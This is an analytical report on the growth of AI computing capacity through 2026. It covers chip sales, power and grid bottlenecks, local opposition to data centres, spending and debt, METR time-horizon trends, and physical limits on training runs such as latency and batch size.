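AI chips differ greatly in computing power, so Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* converts them all into equivalents of the H100, the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024. It compares each chip's peak speed with the H100's, using arithmetic on 8-bit numbers, a low-precision format common in AI. Google's TPU v7, for example, counts as about 2.3 H100-equivalents. Peak speed is only a rough guide to real performance, and the sales figures are estimates, because chip companies don't consistently disclose how many chips they sell.

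By the end of 2025, chip companies had sold a total of about 20 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that about 16 million of these were running, assuming installation takes three months. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimated that computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold over a year. At that rate, the total sold would reach roughly 50 million by the end of 2026. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projected 18 million for 2025 and 40 million for 2026, so supply has kept up with the scenario's assumptions so far.

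In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling about every nine months. Growth was roughly sixfold in 2023, when ChatGPT set off a rush to buy Nvidia's H100 chips. Epoch AI's January 2026 estimate was higher, at 3.3-fold a year, partly because it went back to 2022 and included that rush. Signs of a further slowdown are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before sales of Nvidia's Rubin chips begin.

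The nine-month figure describes sales of new chips, whereas the 20 million is the total of all past sales. If sales had always doubled every nine months, each quarter's sales would be 26% higher than the previous quarter's, and the total would be nearly five times the latest quarter's sales. About 60% of the chips would be less than a year old, and the total would also double every nine months. If sales then levelled off, the total would still increase by 83% in the first year and 45% in the second. A slowdown in sales therefore takes time to affect the total, as does a sudden increase.

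No AI company controls most of the world's AI computing power. Epoch estimates that OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, or 10–15% of the world's working supply, and that the five best-equipped AI developers together probably had less than half. OpenAI's computing power had been growing about fourfold a year, while the world's roughly tripled. A company can outpace the world's supply for a while by renting or buying chips that would otherwise go to others. If OpenAI and Anthropic together started with 20% of the supply and both kept growing at OpenAI's pace, they would hold about 80% within five years. After that, they could grow little faster than chip production.

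### Epoch's 2024 forecast for 2030

In 2024, Epoch AI studied whether the largest training runs could keep growing about fourfold a year until 2030. It considered four possible limits: electricity, chips, data and the "latency wall", which is set by unavoidable delays within a training run. For each limit, Epoch AI projected the supply available in 2030 and calculated the largest run possible. It assumed that a run would last two to nine months and that one company could obtain 10–40% of the world's AI chips.

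| Possible limit | Largest training run in 2030 |
|---|---|
| Electricity | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 FLOP |
| Chips | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 FLOP |
| Data | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 FLOP |
| Latency wall | 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 FLOP |

The study concluded that a training run of about 2 × 10^29 FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030. That is 10,000 times the estimate for GPT-4, roughly the same increase as from GPT-2 to GPT-4. Electricity was likely to become the limit first, followed by chips. The data estimate includes images, audio and video, so it allows larger runs than text alone would.

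The researchers expected packaging and memory to limit chip production, and projected that the number of AI chips made would grow by 30–100% a year. In their central estimate, one developer could devote 100 million H100-equivalents to training by 2030, enough for a run of 9 × 10^29 FLOP. The smaller run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would need almost 20 million H100-equivalents, or a fifth of a world supply of about 100 million.

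Production has since matched or exceeded this forecast. TSMC had planned to expand packaging capacity by 60% a year, but it grew by nearly 90% in 2025. The computing power sold each quarter has grown 2.5-fold a year, while the performance of a typical chip has improved about 1.6-fold a year, which implies that the number of chips has grown by about 55% a year, well within the projected range. At the current rate, the world's stock would pass 100 million H100-equivalents in the second half of 2027. Packaging and memory have been the main constraints, as the study predicted.

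Training runs have been roughly on schedule too. Epoch AI estimates that the largest known run, for xAI's Grok 4 in 2025, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Fourfold annual growth from there would reach 2 × 10^29 around the end of 2029. However, the study forecast what would be feasible, and developers may prefer to use their chips for experiments or customers. Staying on schedule will also get harder, because each further doubling requires a much larger absolute increase in production. According to Epoch's 2026 analysis, once the leading developers hold most of the world's chips, fourfold growth would require annual spending on chips and data centres to more than double every year.

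### How many AI workers a chip can support

The number of chips a company has also limits how many AI researchers it can run. A model with 100 billion active parameters needs about 2 × 10^11 FLOP to produce each token, at two FLOP per active parameter.

Suppose a chip can do 10^15 FLOP per second, roughly the peak speed of an H100 using 16-bit numbers. It won't reach that speed when generating text, because it must keep fetching the model's parameters from memory, and its calculating circuits spend much of the time waiting. If it manages 10% of the peak, its output is:

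(10^15 × 0.1) / (2 × 10^11) = 500 tokens per second

That is about 400 words per second. If each AI worker thinks and writes at 50 tokens per second, one chip supports ten workers.

The largest data centres now have about a million H100-equivalents. In June 2026, Epoch AI expected Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee, to reach 1.1 million the following month, and found that the record for a single site had been doubling every seven months. A million of the chips in this example would produce 500 million tokens per second, enough for ten million workers who never sleep. The number changes a great deal with the assumptions:

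| Assumption changed | AI workers on a million chips |
|---|---|
| None | 10 million |
| The model has a trillion active parameters | 1 million |
| Chips reach 20% of their peak speed | 20 million |
| Each worker runs ten times faster | 1 million |
| Half of the chips run experiments instead | 5 million |

These figures are consistent with Chan and colleagues' estimate of at least millions of automated researchers. But the calculation counts streams of text and doesn't show that each stream is as useful as a good researcher.

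Copying a trained model costs almost nothing, but each copy needs computing power to run. Once a company's chips are fully occupied, running twice as many copies requires either twice as many chips or a model that needs half as much computing power per token. Researchers also compete with paying customers for chips. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reported that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than supply, and that the cost of renting AI chips had risen by about 30% since the start of the year.

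The number of AI workers can still grow faster than raw computing power. Computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, but Epoch found that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold. The second measure includes memory and communication between chips, which affect how much of the time the calculating circuits are waiting, so FLOP figures alone would have underestimated the growth of the potential AI workforce.

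### Why AI could not quickly make more chips

If an AI system suddenly became far better than any human engineer, chips would still take about 16 weeks to make, so almost all those arriving in the first four months would come from wafers already in production. After that, the system could order more only if TSMC and the memory makers had spare capacity. To add capacity, they would have to build production lines and obtain equipment from suppliers that were also short of capacity. The supply of chips would therefore be largely fixed in advance during an intelligence explosion lasting a few months.

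Taking over existing chips would be much faster. A company with 10–15% of the world's working supply could increase its computing power seven- to tenfold by obtaining all the rest. It could also outbid phone makers for advanced wafers. Epoch estimated in 2024 that using all of TSMC's most advanced wafers for AI chips until 2030 would allow training runs about ten times larger, if packaging and memory were no longer in short supply. But a company can make each of these gains only once, and owners of existing chips might refuse to sell.

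Better chip design could get more computing power from the same factories. Nvidia's H100, released in 2022, does 17 times as much computation per dollar as its P100 from 2016. Epoch attributes recent progress to better designs, more tightly packed transistors and arithmetic with fewer digits. Packing transistors more tightly requires better manufacturing. The gains from using fewer digits are mostly used up, since common formats have already shrunk from 32 bits to 8 or 4. That leaves better designs. Engineers do design work largely on computers, and AI might speed it up considerably.

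If chip design became much faster, manufacturing would take up most of the remaining time. If design takes 12 months, manufacturing four and installation one, a new chip is ready after 17 months. Cutting design to one month would reduce the total to six, making the whole process less than three times as fast. The first version would also have to work, because correcting a mistake in the silicon would mean another round of manufacturing.

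A better design also improves only the chips made after it. The world's computing power currently grows about 2.5-fold a year, so a year's new chips add 1.5 times the original stock. If every new chip were suddenly twice as powerful, they would add three times the original stock, making the total four times as large after a year. Software that halved the computing needed per token could double the number of AI workers on existing chips almost immediately.

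## Electricity, building sites and money

Each new chip needs space in a data centre, electricity and funding. In its 2024 study, Epoch AI expected electricity to limit the largest training runs before chips or data did. OpenAI and its partners are building a campus called Stargate in Abilene, Texas. *What's really slowing down the AI buildout* (Gillett, 2026) puts its peak demand at 1.2 gigawatts (GW), as much as 313,000 typical American homes. The campus will probably cost well over $40 billion.

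### How a data centre gets its power

Most data centres take their power from the public grid. Before connecting a data centre or a new power plant, the grid's operator studies how it will change the flow of power and whether the lines and substations need upgrades. Operators usually take projects in the order they applied, so a valuable project can wait behind less important ones. The median power plant waited less than 20 months for a connection in 2005 and 55 months in 2023. Gillett concludes that the United States has enough electricity for its data centres but can't get it to them quickly.

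The site also needs power transformers, which reduce the high voltage of long-distance lines to a level a building can use. Global Data Center Hub's *The Four-Year Wait for a Transformer* (2026) cites a survey by the consultancy Wood Mackenzie in which large units took an average of 128 weeks to arrive. Mercer's *Why some data centers wait years for electricity* (2026) reports that a data centre takes one to three years to build and new grid infrastructure takes five to 15, so a building may be ready long before its power is.

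| What the site depends on | Usual wait |
|---|---|
| The data centre building | 1–3 years |
| A large transformer | 128 weeks (about 2.5 years) |
| The largest transformers, which connect power plants to the grid | 144 weeks (about 2.8 years) |
| A grid connection for a new power plant | 55 months (about 4.6 years) in 2023 |
| New grid infrastructure | 5–15 years |

Developers can shorten the wait by generating electricity on the site, usually with gas turbines. The data centre can then open before its grid connection is ready and keep the turbines as a backup afterwards. Turbines are scarce too, so buyers order them early. Chevron ordered seven large turbines from the manufacturer GE Vernova about two years before it signed a 20-year contract to supply Microsoft with the electricity they generate.

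Batteries can release power almost instantly, though they don't generate it. They smooth the sudden swings in demand when thousands of chips start or stop together, and they can carry a site through a brief shortage. They also make it easier for a data centre to offer flexible demand, which means drawing less from the grid when it is busiest. A grid has to be large enough for its busiest hours, typically on very hot or very cold days, so it has spare capacity for most of the year. If a data centre agrees to draw less during those hours, by using batteries or generators or by postponing some work, the grid operator may be able to connect it without waiting for a new power plant. Gillett argues that the present rules do too little to reward such offers. *The data center boom continues apace, but projects face mounting obstacles* (Martucci, 2026) reports that developers are turning to flexible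 demand and to technologies they once considered too unwieldy.

On-site power usually costs more than grid power, but electricity is a small part of the cost of an AI data centre. If Stargate costs $40 billion and lasts six years, a typical working life for servers, that comes to $6.7 billion a year. Running continuously at 1.2 GW uses 10.5 million megawatt-hours a year, which would cost about $840 million at $80 per megawatt-hour. If the price of electricity doubled, the total annual cost would rise by only 11%, from about $7.5 billion to $8.4 billion. A company with customers waiting would probably pay that to open a year earlier.

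### How much power AI uses

In *Scaling Intelligence*, a white paper written with the electricity research institute EPRI, Epoch AI forecast that the largest training run of 2030 will draw 4–16 GW. The forecast starts from the growth in training compute and divides it by two things that reduce the power needed, more efficient chips and longer training runs:

growth in power = growth in compute / (growth in efficiency × growth in duration)

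Training compute has been growing four- to fivefold a year. The energy efficiency of leading AI chips has improved by 40% a year, and training runs have become 26–50% longer each year. At the midpoints of these ranges, power grows about 2.3-fold a year (4.5 / (1.4 × 1.38)), close to the 2.2-fold growth that Epoch measured. Many runs now last more than 100 days, and developers don't want to wait much longer for a new model, so Epoch expects duration to grow by only 10–20% a year. That would raise the growth in power to about 2.8-fold. The largest runs drew a little over 100 megawatts in 2025. Five years of growth at 2.2-fold would bring that to about 5 GW, and growth at 2.8-fold to about 17 GW, close to the two ends of Epoch's range.

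This is a forecast of demand, and Epoch did not model supply in detail. It was unsure that the upper end would be feasible by 2030. Even a 4 GW run would need more power than three Stargate campuses, but the chips don't all have to be in one place. Google DeepMind has already trained models across several campuses, and companies have announced plans for single sites of several gigawatts.

Training accounts for only about a third of AI's power use, with experiments and inference taking similar shares. Epoch estimated that American AI data centres had a capacity of about 5 GW in 2025, and considered more than 50 GW in the United States and 100 GW worldwide plausible by 2030. Chip sales suggest that the world may reach 100 GW sooner. An H100 draws roughly 1.4 kW, including its share of server and cooling power, and newer chips need less for the same amount of computing. At 1 to 1.4 kW per H100-equivalent,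 the 16 million running at the end of 2025 needed 16–22 GW. Computing capacity has since grown about 2.6-fold. If efficiency improved by 40%, AI now uses roughly 30–40 GW, and will pass 100 GW in 2028 if its power use keeps growing at the same rate.

Forty gigawatts of continuous use is only about 1% of the world's electricity. The difficulty is delivering very large amounts to particular places within a year or two.

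### Which shortages stop construction

A rich company can get around many of these shortages by paying for expensive on-site power and by ordering turbines and transformers before it has a site for them. It can do much less about a power line that takes ten years to build. When equipment makers are already working at full capacity, speeding up one buyer's delivery delays another's. Martucci reports shortages of skilled workers as well as equipment, and a prediction by Goldman Sachs that only 50–60% of planned data centre capacity will come online. Planned capacity is a poor baseline, however, because developers announce projects before they have secured power, customers or finance.

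So far, these shortages have delayed individual sites more than they have slowed the whole industry. In October 2026, Microsoft cut its planned capital spending for the year by only 3%, from $175 billion to $170 billion, because outside suppliers were late in delivering capacity. The supply of memory chips has probably limited the industry more than electricity has. Electricity could become the tighter limit, because keeping up the same percentage growth means adding more gigawatts each year.

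The waiting times matter more for a sudden intelligence explosion. A large transformer ordered in December 2026 would arrive, on average, in mid-2029. As with chips, AI that began to improve itself rapidly in 2027 would have to work almost entirely with sites and electrical equipment already ordered.

### Local opposition

A town's refusal of permission is harder to overcome, because a higher offer may not reverse it. On 3 November 2026, voters in ten American states decided 41 local ballot measures on data centres and favoured limits in 40. Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026) quotes CNBC, which described all 41 as proposed restrictions, but *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026) reports that voters approved 27 measures that limited or opposed data centres and defeated 13 that would have favoured them. The one exception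 was in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected an extra review for certain developments.

Of the 40 results, 21 were in Ohio and nine were non-binding statements of opinion. The approved measures included five complete bans, 12 partial bans and three six-month moratoriums. Grove City, Ohio, now requires a public vote on any development that would use more than 50 acres, 20 megawatts or 500,000 gallons of water a day.

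Some votes blocked specific plans. Voters in Wilmington, Ohio, rejected four proposals to rezone residential land for data centres. Boulder City, Nevada, refused to allow data centres on one area of land, and Ashville, Ohio, rejected the terms guiding its negotiations with the data centre company EdgeConneX. Betz (2026), in *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*, attributes the results to worries about electricity bills, local control and the speed of construction. Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, adds pollution, which on-site gas turbines make worse. Installing these turbines is the quickest way to get power without relying on the grid, but it can provoke more opposition.

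A local ban stops a project at one site, but the developer can try another of the country's more than 3,000 counties or go abroad. For now, local opposition mostly adds to the time and cost of finding a site. It would limit construction much more if states or the federal government adopted similar bans, or if the towns with good grid connections refused projects.

### Spending, debt and revenue

Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta together spent more than $210 billion on servers, buildings and other long-lasting assets (capital spending) in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier, according to figures collected in *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). They expect to spend $720–740 billion in the whole year, and Fitzgerald thinks a trillion dollars is likely in 2027. Not all of this is for AI. About a third of Amazon's spending in the quarter, for example, was outside its cloud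 computing business.

The companies used to pay for their data centres comfortably out of profits. Their combined free cash flow, the cash left after capital spending, was $209 billion in the year to September 2025. A year later it had fallen to $62 billion, and in the latest quarter it was negative at Amazon, Google and Meta. If spending keeps growing this fast, more of the money will have to come from new revenue or from lenders and investors.

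Borrowing has already increased. Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) reports the Bank of England's estimate that the largest cloud companies will issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, over twice as much as in 2025. These companies' debts and off-balance-sheet commitments now exceed $4 trillion. Google alone has committed to $924 billion in future purchases.

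The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published in November, warned that this financing is "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". Financing is circular when, for example, a chipmaker invests in an AI company that spends the money on the chipmaker's products. If the AI company fails, the chipmaker loses both an investment and a customer. Financing is opaque when companies borrow through separate legal entities, supported by leases and guarantees, which makes it hard to see who would bear a loss. The Bank also thought that AI companies' demand for capital might be raising interest rates around the world, and that these companies could struggle to meet their commitments if investors lowered their expectations of AI revenue. Those expectations can change quickly. In one week of November, companies on the Nasdaq stock exchange lost more than $4 trillion in value, though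 prices later partly recovered.

A financial crisis would stop many new orders, but existing chips and buildings would keep working, and somebody would buy them from bankrupt owners. The crisis would therefore delay AI progress, possibly for a long time, without setting a permanent limit on it.

Whether lenders get their money back depends on revenue. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd calculates that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025, and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. Part of this acceleration came from Anthropic's rising share of the total, since Anthropic had been growing about tenfold a year and OpenAI three- to fourfold. Todd expected the average growth rate either to approach tenfold or, if Anthropic could no longer take customers from OpenAI, to fall back.

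The revenue has to be very large to justify the spending. Google puts about 65% of its technical spending into servers and networking equipment, which last about six years, and the rest into buildings, which last seven to 40. If the four companies' $730 billion for 2026 is split the same way, and buildings last 20 years, the assets bought that year will lose about $90 billion in value annually. After six years of spending at the same level, the annual loss would be about $550 billion, not counting wages, electricity and interest. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* projected that revenue growing threefold a year would exceed hundreds of billions of dollars before 2030. The investment could therefore pay for itself if revenue keeps growing at close to its recent rate, but a few years of ordinary growth would leave a large shortfall.

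### When spending would reach world GDP

Capital spending can't outgrow the economy forever, because it is part of the economy's output. World GDP is about $120 trillion. Suppose that it grows by 5% a year in dollars and that the four companies' spending, starting from $730 billion in 2026, keeps growing by 84%. The time until the two are equal is:

years = ln(120 / 0.73) / ln(1.84 / 1.05) ≈ 9

| Year | Spending at 84% growth | Share of world GDP |
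|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $0.73 trillion | 0.6% |
| 2028 | $2.5 trillion | 1.9% |
| 2030 | $8.4 trillion | 6% |
| 2033 | $52 trillion | 31% |
| 2035 | $176 trillion | 95% |

Growth would have to slow well before 2035. The world invests only about a quarter of its GDP, including in houses, roads and factories, and four companies' data centres would need more than that by 2033. Lenders would probably refuse to fund this much earlier. The slowdown may be near, since spending a trillion dollars in 2027 would be an increase of only about 37%. If growth stayed at 37%, spending would not reach world GDP until the mid-2040s.

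Even if spending grew no faster than the economy, computing power would keep growing because chips improve. From Nvidia's P100 to its H100, computation per dollar rose about 60% a year. At that rate, the amount of compute bought would grow almost threefold a year if spending grew 84% a year, and about 1.7-fold if spending grew only 5%. The economy's size therefore limits how fast compute can grow, but doesn't by itself stop AI progress.

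### How revenue can pay for more compute

The table is based on the world economy growing at its usual rate, but AI might speed up that growth. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) describes an economic feedback loop in which better AI raises output, and the extra output pays for compute and data that make AI better still. This loop can operate even if people do all the AI research. Each generation of models has to earn enough to pay for a larger one.

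The loop can also relieve some shortages. Todd notes that an H100 rents for about $2 an hour and can run about ten AI workers at the level of GPT-5. If AI could do an office worker's job, the rental price might rise towards a typical American office wage, about $50 an hour. Data centre owners could then afford much more expensive electricity, and chipmakers would have a strong reason to build factories.

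New factories and power lines would still take years. In the meantime, more revenue mostly raises the price of existing chips, as it began to do in early 2026. Todd doubted that Anthropic could keep up its growth from the first months of that year, partly because there wasn't enough compute to buy. Investors speed up the loop by paying for data centres before the revenue arrives, so if they lost confidence, the loop could slow even while revenue was growing.

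Cunningham and colleagues warn that power, capital or the growth of the wider economy may yet constrain compute. The loop in which better AI attracts investment in more compute also depends on how much customers gain from AI, and so on productivity inside ordinary firms. This loop is a good reason to expect heavy investment to last longer than it would in an industry whose product was not improving, but a weaker reason to expect an intelligence explosion within months, because each round of investment has to wait for construction.

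### What a compute slowdown would do

METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures their progress by time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete at a given success rate, usually 50%. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person would take. From 2019 to 2025, the time horizon doubled about every seven months, while developers' compute also grew exponentially. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) asked what would happen to the time horizon if compute grew more slowly, in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*.

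In their model, the time horizon Y depends on training compute C multiplied by algorithmic efficiency A. The rate at which A improves depends on the compute used for experiments, E:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) E^λ

Here λ measures how much extra experiments help, and β how quickly new ideas become harder to find. After a while, A grows at λ/β times the growth rate of E. A slowdown in compute therefore does damage twice, by making training runs smaller and by making algorithms improve more slowly. If training and experiments keep the same shares of the total, the result is a simple rule:

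growth rate of Y = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth rate of compute

The number γ is the percentage by which the time horizon lengthens when training compute increases by 1%. Whitfill and colleagues estimated it at about 0.45 and cite an estimate of about 0.95 for λ/β at OpenAI, so the time horizon should grow at nearly the same rate as compute. If the growth rate of compute halves, the time horizon will double every 14 months instead of every seven. A fall in compute growth from threefold to 1.7-fold a year is roughly such a halving, because compute would then take about two years to triple instead of one.

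To test the rule, they compared models of different sizes within two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Each family's models had the same training methods but different amounts of compute. On logarithmic scales, the time horizon rose with compute in roughly a straight line, levelling off somewhat among the largest models. They considered this consistent with the theory but not decisive, since it came from only two families.

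They then applied the rule to OpenAI's own spending projections, in which compute grows at its old rate until about 2028 and then more slowly. A model that completes month-long tasks half the time would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. One that completes them 80% of the time would arrive seven years later than the trend implies. Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them happens after the slowdown. If the levelling off among the largest models is real, the delays are longer still, and even a model that completes week-long tasks half the time would arrive seven years late instead of two.

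These results depend on the assumption that only compute, not research labour, drives better algorithms. Whitfill and colleagues state that this rules out an intelligence explosion based on software alone. When they added human researchers to the model, assuming that OpenAI's staff grows 1.6-fold a year, halving the growth rate of compute still reduced the growth rate of the time horizon by about 45%. A workforce of AI researchers could grow much faster, which would compensate for more of the lost compute.

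In its original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR expected limits on compute to slow progress "somewhat", partly offset by more investment in algorithms. It also expected AI to automate a substantial part of AI research once time horizons reached tens of hours. Public models are now at about that level. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported time horizons of up to 27 hours, doubling about every 3.6 months. That is tenfold growth a year, compared with a little over threefold on the old trend.

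A month of full-time work is about 167 hours, so the 50% time horizon needs about 2.6 more doublings to reach it. At the current pace, that would happen around September 2027, two years before the date Whitfill and colleagues gave for the old trend and well before the slowdown they modelled. Claude Opus 4.6, released in early 2026, had a time horizon of 14 hours at a 50% success rate but only one hour at 80%. If that gap persists, the 80% time horizon would reach a month in late 2028. These dates are rough because METR has changed its set of tasks since 2025.

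The forecast dates now look much too late, but nobody can yet test the prediction of a slowdown beginning in 2028. The record is harder to reconcile with the rule that links the time horizon to compute. The growth rate of the time horizon has nearly doubled, so by this rule compute should now be growing about tenfold a year, but the world's computing capacity grew only 2.6-fold.

One explanation is that developers have moved compute into reinforcement learning, which improves performance on long tasks especially quickly. *metr time horizons now 10x year*, a post on the forum LessWrong, described tenfold annual growth in time horizons early in 2026 and predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a large share of spending. By November the pace had not slowed. If this explanation is right, progress will eventually depend more on growth in total compute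 again, and a slowdown in that growth could cause delays like those in the forecast.

The other explanation is that AI is already doing part of the research. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) summarises an assessment in which METR found capabilities advancing about twice as fast as before October 2025 and attributed most of the increase to AI's own contribution. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative, so the evidence is hard for outsiders to check. If METR is right, research labour does matter, and slower growth in compute would delay AI progress less than Whitfill and colleagues calculated.

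## Physical limits on training runs and chips

A company with enough money and electricity can use more chips for a training run, but the run does not always finish sooner. Parts of the calculation have to happen one after another, and signals take time to travel between chips.

### Why training happens in sequence

Developers train a model on batches of text and update its parameters after each batch. Each update depends on the previous one, so the updates can't happen at the same time. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes training the V4-Pro model on 33 trillion tokens in batches of up to 94.4 million, which takes at least 350,000 updates.

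Each update contains a sequence of its own. A neural network consists of layers, and each layer works on the output of the one before. The batch passes forward through every layer to produce predictions, and the calculation of errors then passes back through every layer in reverse order. Most of the arithmetic is matrix multiplication, which combines large tables of numbers. Many chips can share each step in several ways:

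| Method | What each chip takes | When chips exchange results |
|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism | Part of the batch | Once per update |
| Pipeline parallelism | Some of the layers | When work passes to the next group of layers |
| Tensor parallelism | Part of every layer | After every one or two matrix multiplications |
| Expert parallelism | Some of the "experts", parts of a layer that each handle only some tokens | In every layer |

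Developers combine these methods. Falcon-180B's developers divided each batch 64 ways, the layers into eight groups and each layer into eight parts, which occupied 64 × 8 × 8 = 4,096 chips. Dividing the work more finely requires more communication between chips. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (2026) identifies communication as the main bottleneck in training the Apertus model on up to 4,096 chips. Every exchange had a fixed delay, so the engineers merged frequent small exchanges into fewer, larger ones.

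### The latency wall

Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* derives the largest run that these delays allow. Suppose a model has N parameters and trains on 20N tokens, as the Chinchilla rule recommends, in batches of B tokens. It needs 20N/B updates. If it has n layers, with two matrix multiplications in each, one update requires 4n multiplications in a row, counting both directions. Let t be the latency, the shortest possible time for one multiplication and the exchange of results that follows. The whole run then lasts at least:

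T = (20N/B) × 4nt = 80Nnt/B

Solving for N gives the largest model that a developer can train in time T. Since compute is 6 × N × 20N, or 120N², the largest run is:

C = 120 × (TB / 80nt)²

Buying more chips can't raise the limit that latency puts on a training run, because the formula for that limit doesn't include the number of chips. Epoch AI assumes a three-month run, batches of 4 million tokens, 120 layers and a latency of 9 microseconds. Each update then takes at least 4.3 milliseconds, so three months allow about 1.8 billion updates. The largest model that could be trained in that time would have roughly 400 trillion parameters, and training it would take about 2 × 10^31 FLOP. This limit, the "latency wall", is about 40,000 times the estimated compute for Grok 4, the largest known training run.

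Squaring makes the result very sensitive to its inputs. Doubling the batch size or halving the latency allows a run four times as large. With one week instead of 13, a developer would face a limit about 170 times lower, near 10^29 FLOP. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), whose paper *Data movement limits to frontier model training* is the basis for Epoch's article, consider the estimate reliable only to within a factor of ten or a hundred.

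Epoch AI's 2024 study *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* reached similar figures from different assumptions. It allowed nine months for training and batches of 60 million tokens, but also assumed more layers and a longer delay in each. The limit was 6 × 10^31 FLOP counting only the delays inside an eight-chip server, and 7 × 10^30 FLOP including those between servers.

### Where efficiency starts to fall

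Chips would spend much of their time waiting for data long before training runs reached the latency wall. An H100 can do about 300 multiplications, each with an addition, in the time it takes to move one byte to or from its memory. To stay busy, it needs to multiply tables of numbers with at least about 900 rows and columns. When more chips share a calculation, each gets a smaller piece. Halving the sides of two square tables cuts the arithmetic to an eighth but the data only to a quarter, so at some size moving the data takes longer than the arithmetic. Moving data between chips causes the same problem.

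Erdil and Schneider-Joseph simulated three-month training runs on H100s, searching for the fastest way to divide the work. In runs larger than about 2 × 10^28 FLOP, the chips ran at less than 80% of the efficiency that a single chip can sustain. Newer chips don't necessarily raise this limit. The threshold was slightly higher for the older A100, at 3 × 10^28 FLOP, because the H100's arithmetic speed had improved more than its memory and the links between chips.

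Past this threshold, extra chips still speed up training, though each contributes less. Only at the latency wall do they stop helping altogether. The simulation also shows what better hardware could do:

| Change to the H100 system | Largest efficient run (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| None | 2 × 10^28 |
| All delays ten times shorter | 1 × 10^29 |
| The fast links inside a server extended to all chips | 4 × 10^29 |
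| Both | 5 × 10^31 |
| Shorter delays and unlimited network capacity | 9 × 10^31 |

Faster links are easier to achieve than lower latency. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph calculated that Nvidia's SuperPOD, which was already available in 2024 and has much faster connections between servers, could raise the efficient limit to around 10^30 FLOP. According to Epoch AI, latency has improved more slowly since 2017 than any other relevant measure of hardware performance. A tenfold cut may be the most engineers can achieve without a major change of technology, and it would raise the latency wall a hundredfold.

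### Larger batches

Developers can also change how they train. A larger batch gives a more accurate estimate of how to adjust the parameters, so each update can achieve more. Eventually the estimate is accurate enough, and adding text to the batch brings little benefit. The size at which this happens is the critical batch size, K. In the approximation that Erdil and Schneider-Joseph cite, the progress made by one update is:

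progress = maximum progress / (1 + K/B)

A batch of size K achieves half the maximum progress, and a batch four times as large achieves 80%. The larger batch therefore uses four times the computation for only 1.6 times the progress.

Epoch's example uses a batch size of 4 million tokens, as GPT-3 and Falcon-180B did. Developers now use far larger batches. DeepSeek used 94.4 million tokens for V4-Pro. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports a batch size of 100.6 million throughout a run of 45 trillion tokens, and *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* gives a maximum of 134 million.

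One reason is better optimisers, the rules that turn an estimate of a model's errors into adjustments to its parameters. The long-standing choice, AdamW, scales the adjustment to each parameter separately, while newer optimisers such as Muon and SOAP take account of how the parameters in a table relate to one another. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (Khona, Vavre and colleagues, 2026), a study from NVIDIA, compared all three on models with up to 72 billion parameters. With batches of up to 100 million tokens, AdamW's results got worse, while Muon and SOAP still trained models efficiently. The largest tests used about 5 × 10^22 FLOP, but DeepSeek used Muon in a run about 200 times larger.

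The critical batch size also grows with the amount of training data. *Power Lines* (2025) cites a formula from experiments on a small model, K = 22.91 × D^0.47, where K is the critical batch size and D is the number of training tokens. For DeepSeek's 33 trillion tokens, the formula gives 52 million, the same order of magnitude as the batch DeepSeek chose. The critical size also rises during a run. In *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025) started with small batches and enlarged them as training went on. Their one-billion-parameter model ended up slightly better than the original version, with 43% fewer updates.

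Using DeepSeek's batch size in the formula raises the latency wall more than 500-fold. But V4-Pro trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, counting all its parameters, and uses only about 1/33 of them for any one token. The same number of updates therefore took about 1/33 of the computation it would have taken if every token used all the parameters. The net gain is about 17-fold, which puts the wall near 3 × 10^32 FLOP.

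Larger batches raise the efficiency threshold too. When Epoch AI let the batch size grow with training data at nearly the rate in the formula above, the threshold rose from 2 × 10^28 to 3 × 10^30 FLOP. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph got 3 × 10^33 FLOP by assuming even faster growth, which they considered rather optimistic.

Shallower models would also help, because they need fewer steps per update. NVIDIA's test models with 30 billion and 72 billion parameters both have 52 layers, so a larger model doesn't always have to be deeper. There is little research on how much performance a very wide, shallow model would lose.

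### Repeated text makes the problem worse

A shortage of text, by contrast, favours smaller batches. In *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining*, Min (2026) trained small models many times over on the same text. They did best with much smaller batches than usual, probably because the noise in small batches reduces memorisation. The best batch size for a 1.5-billion-parameter model was 262,000 tokens, a third or less of the size predicted by rules for single-pass training.

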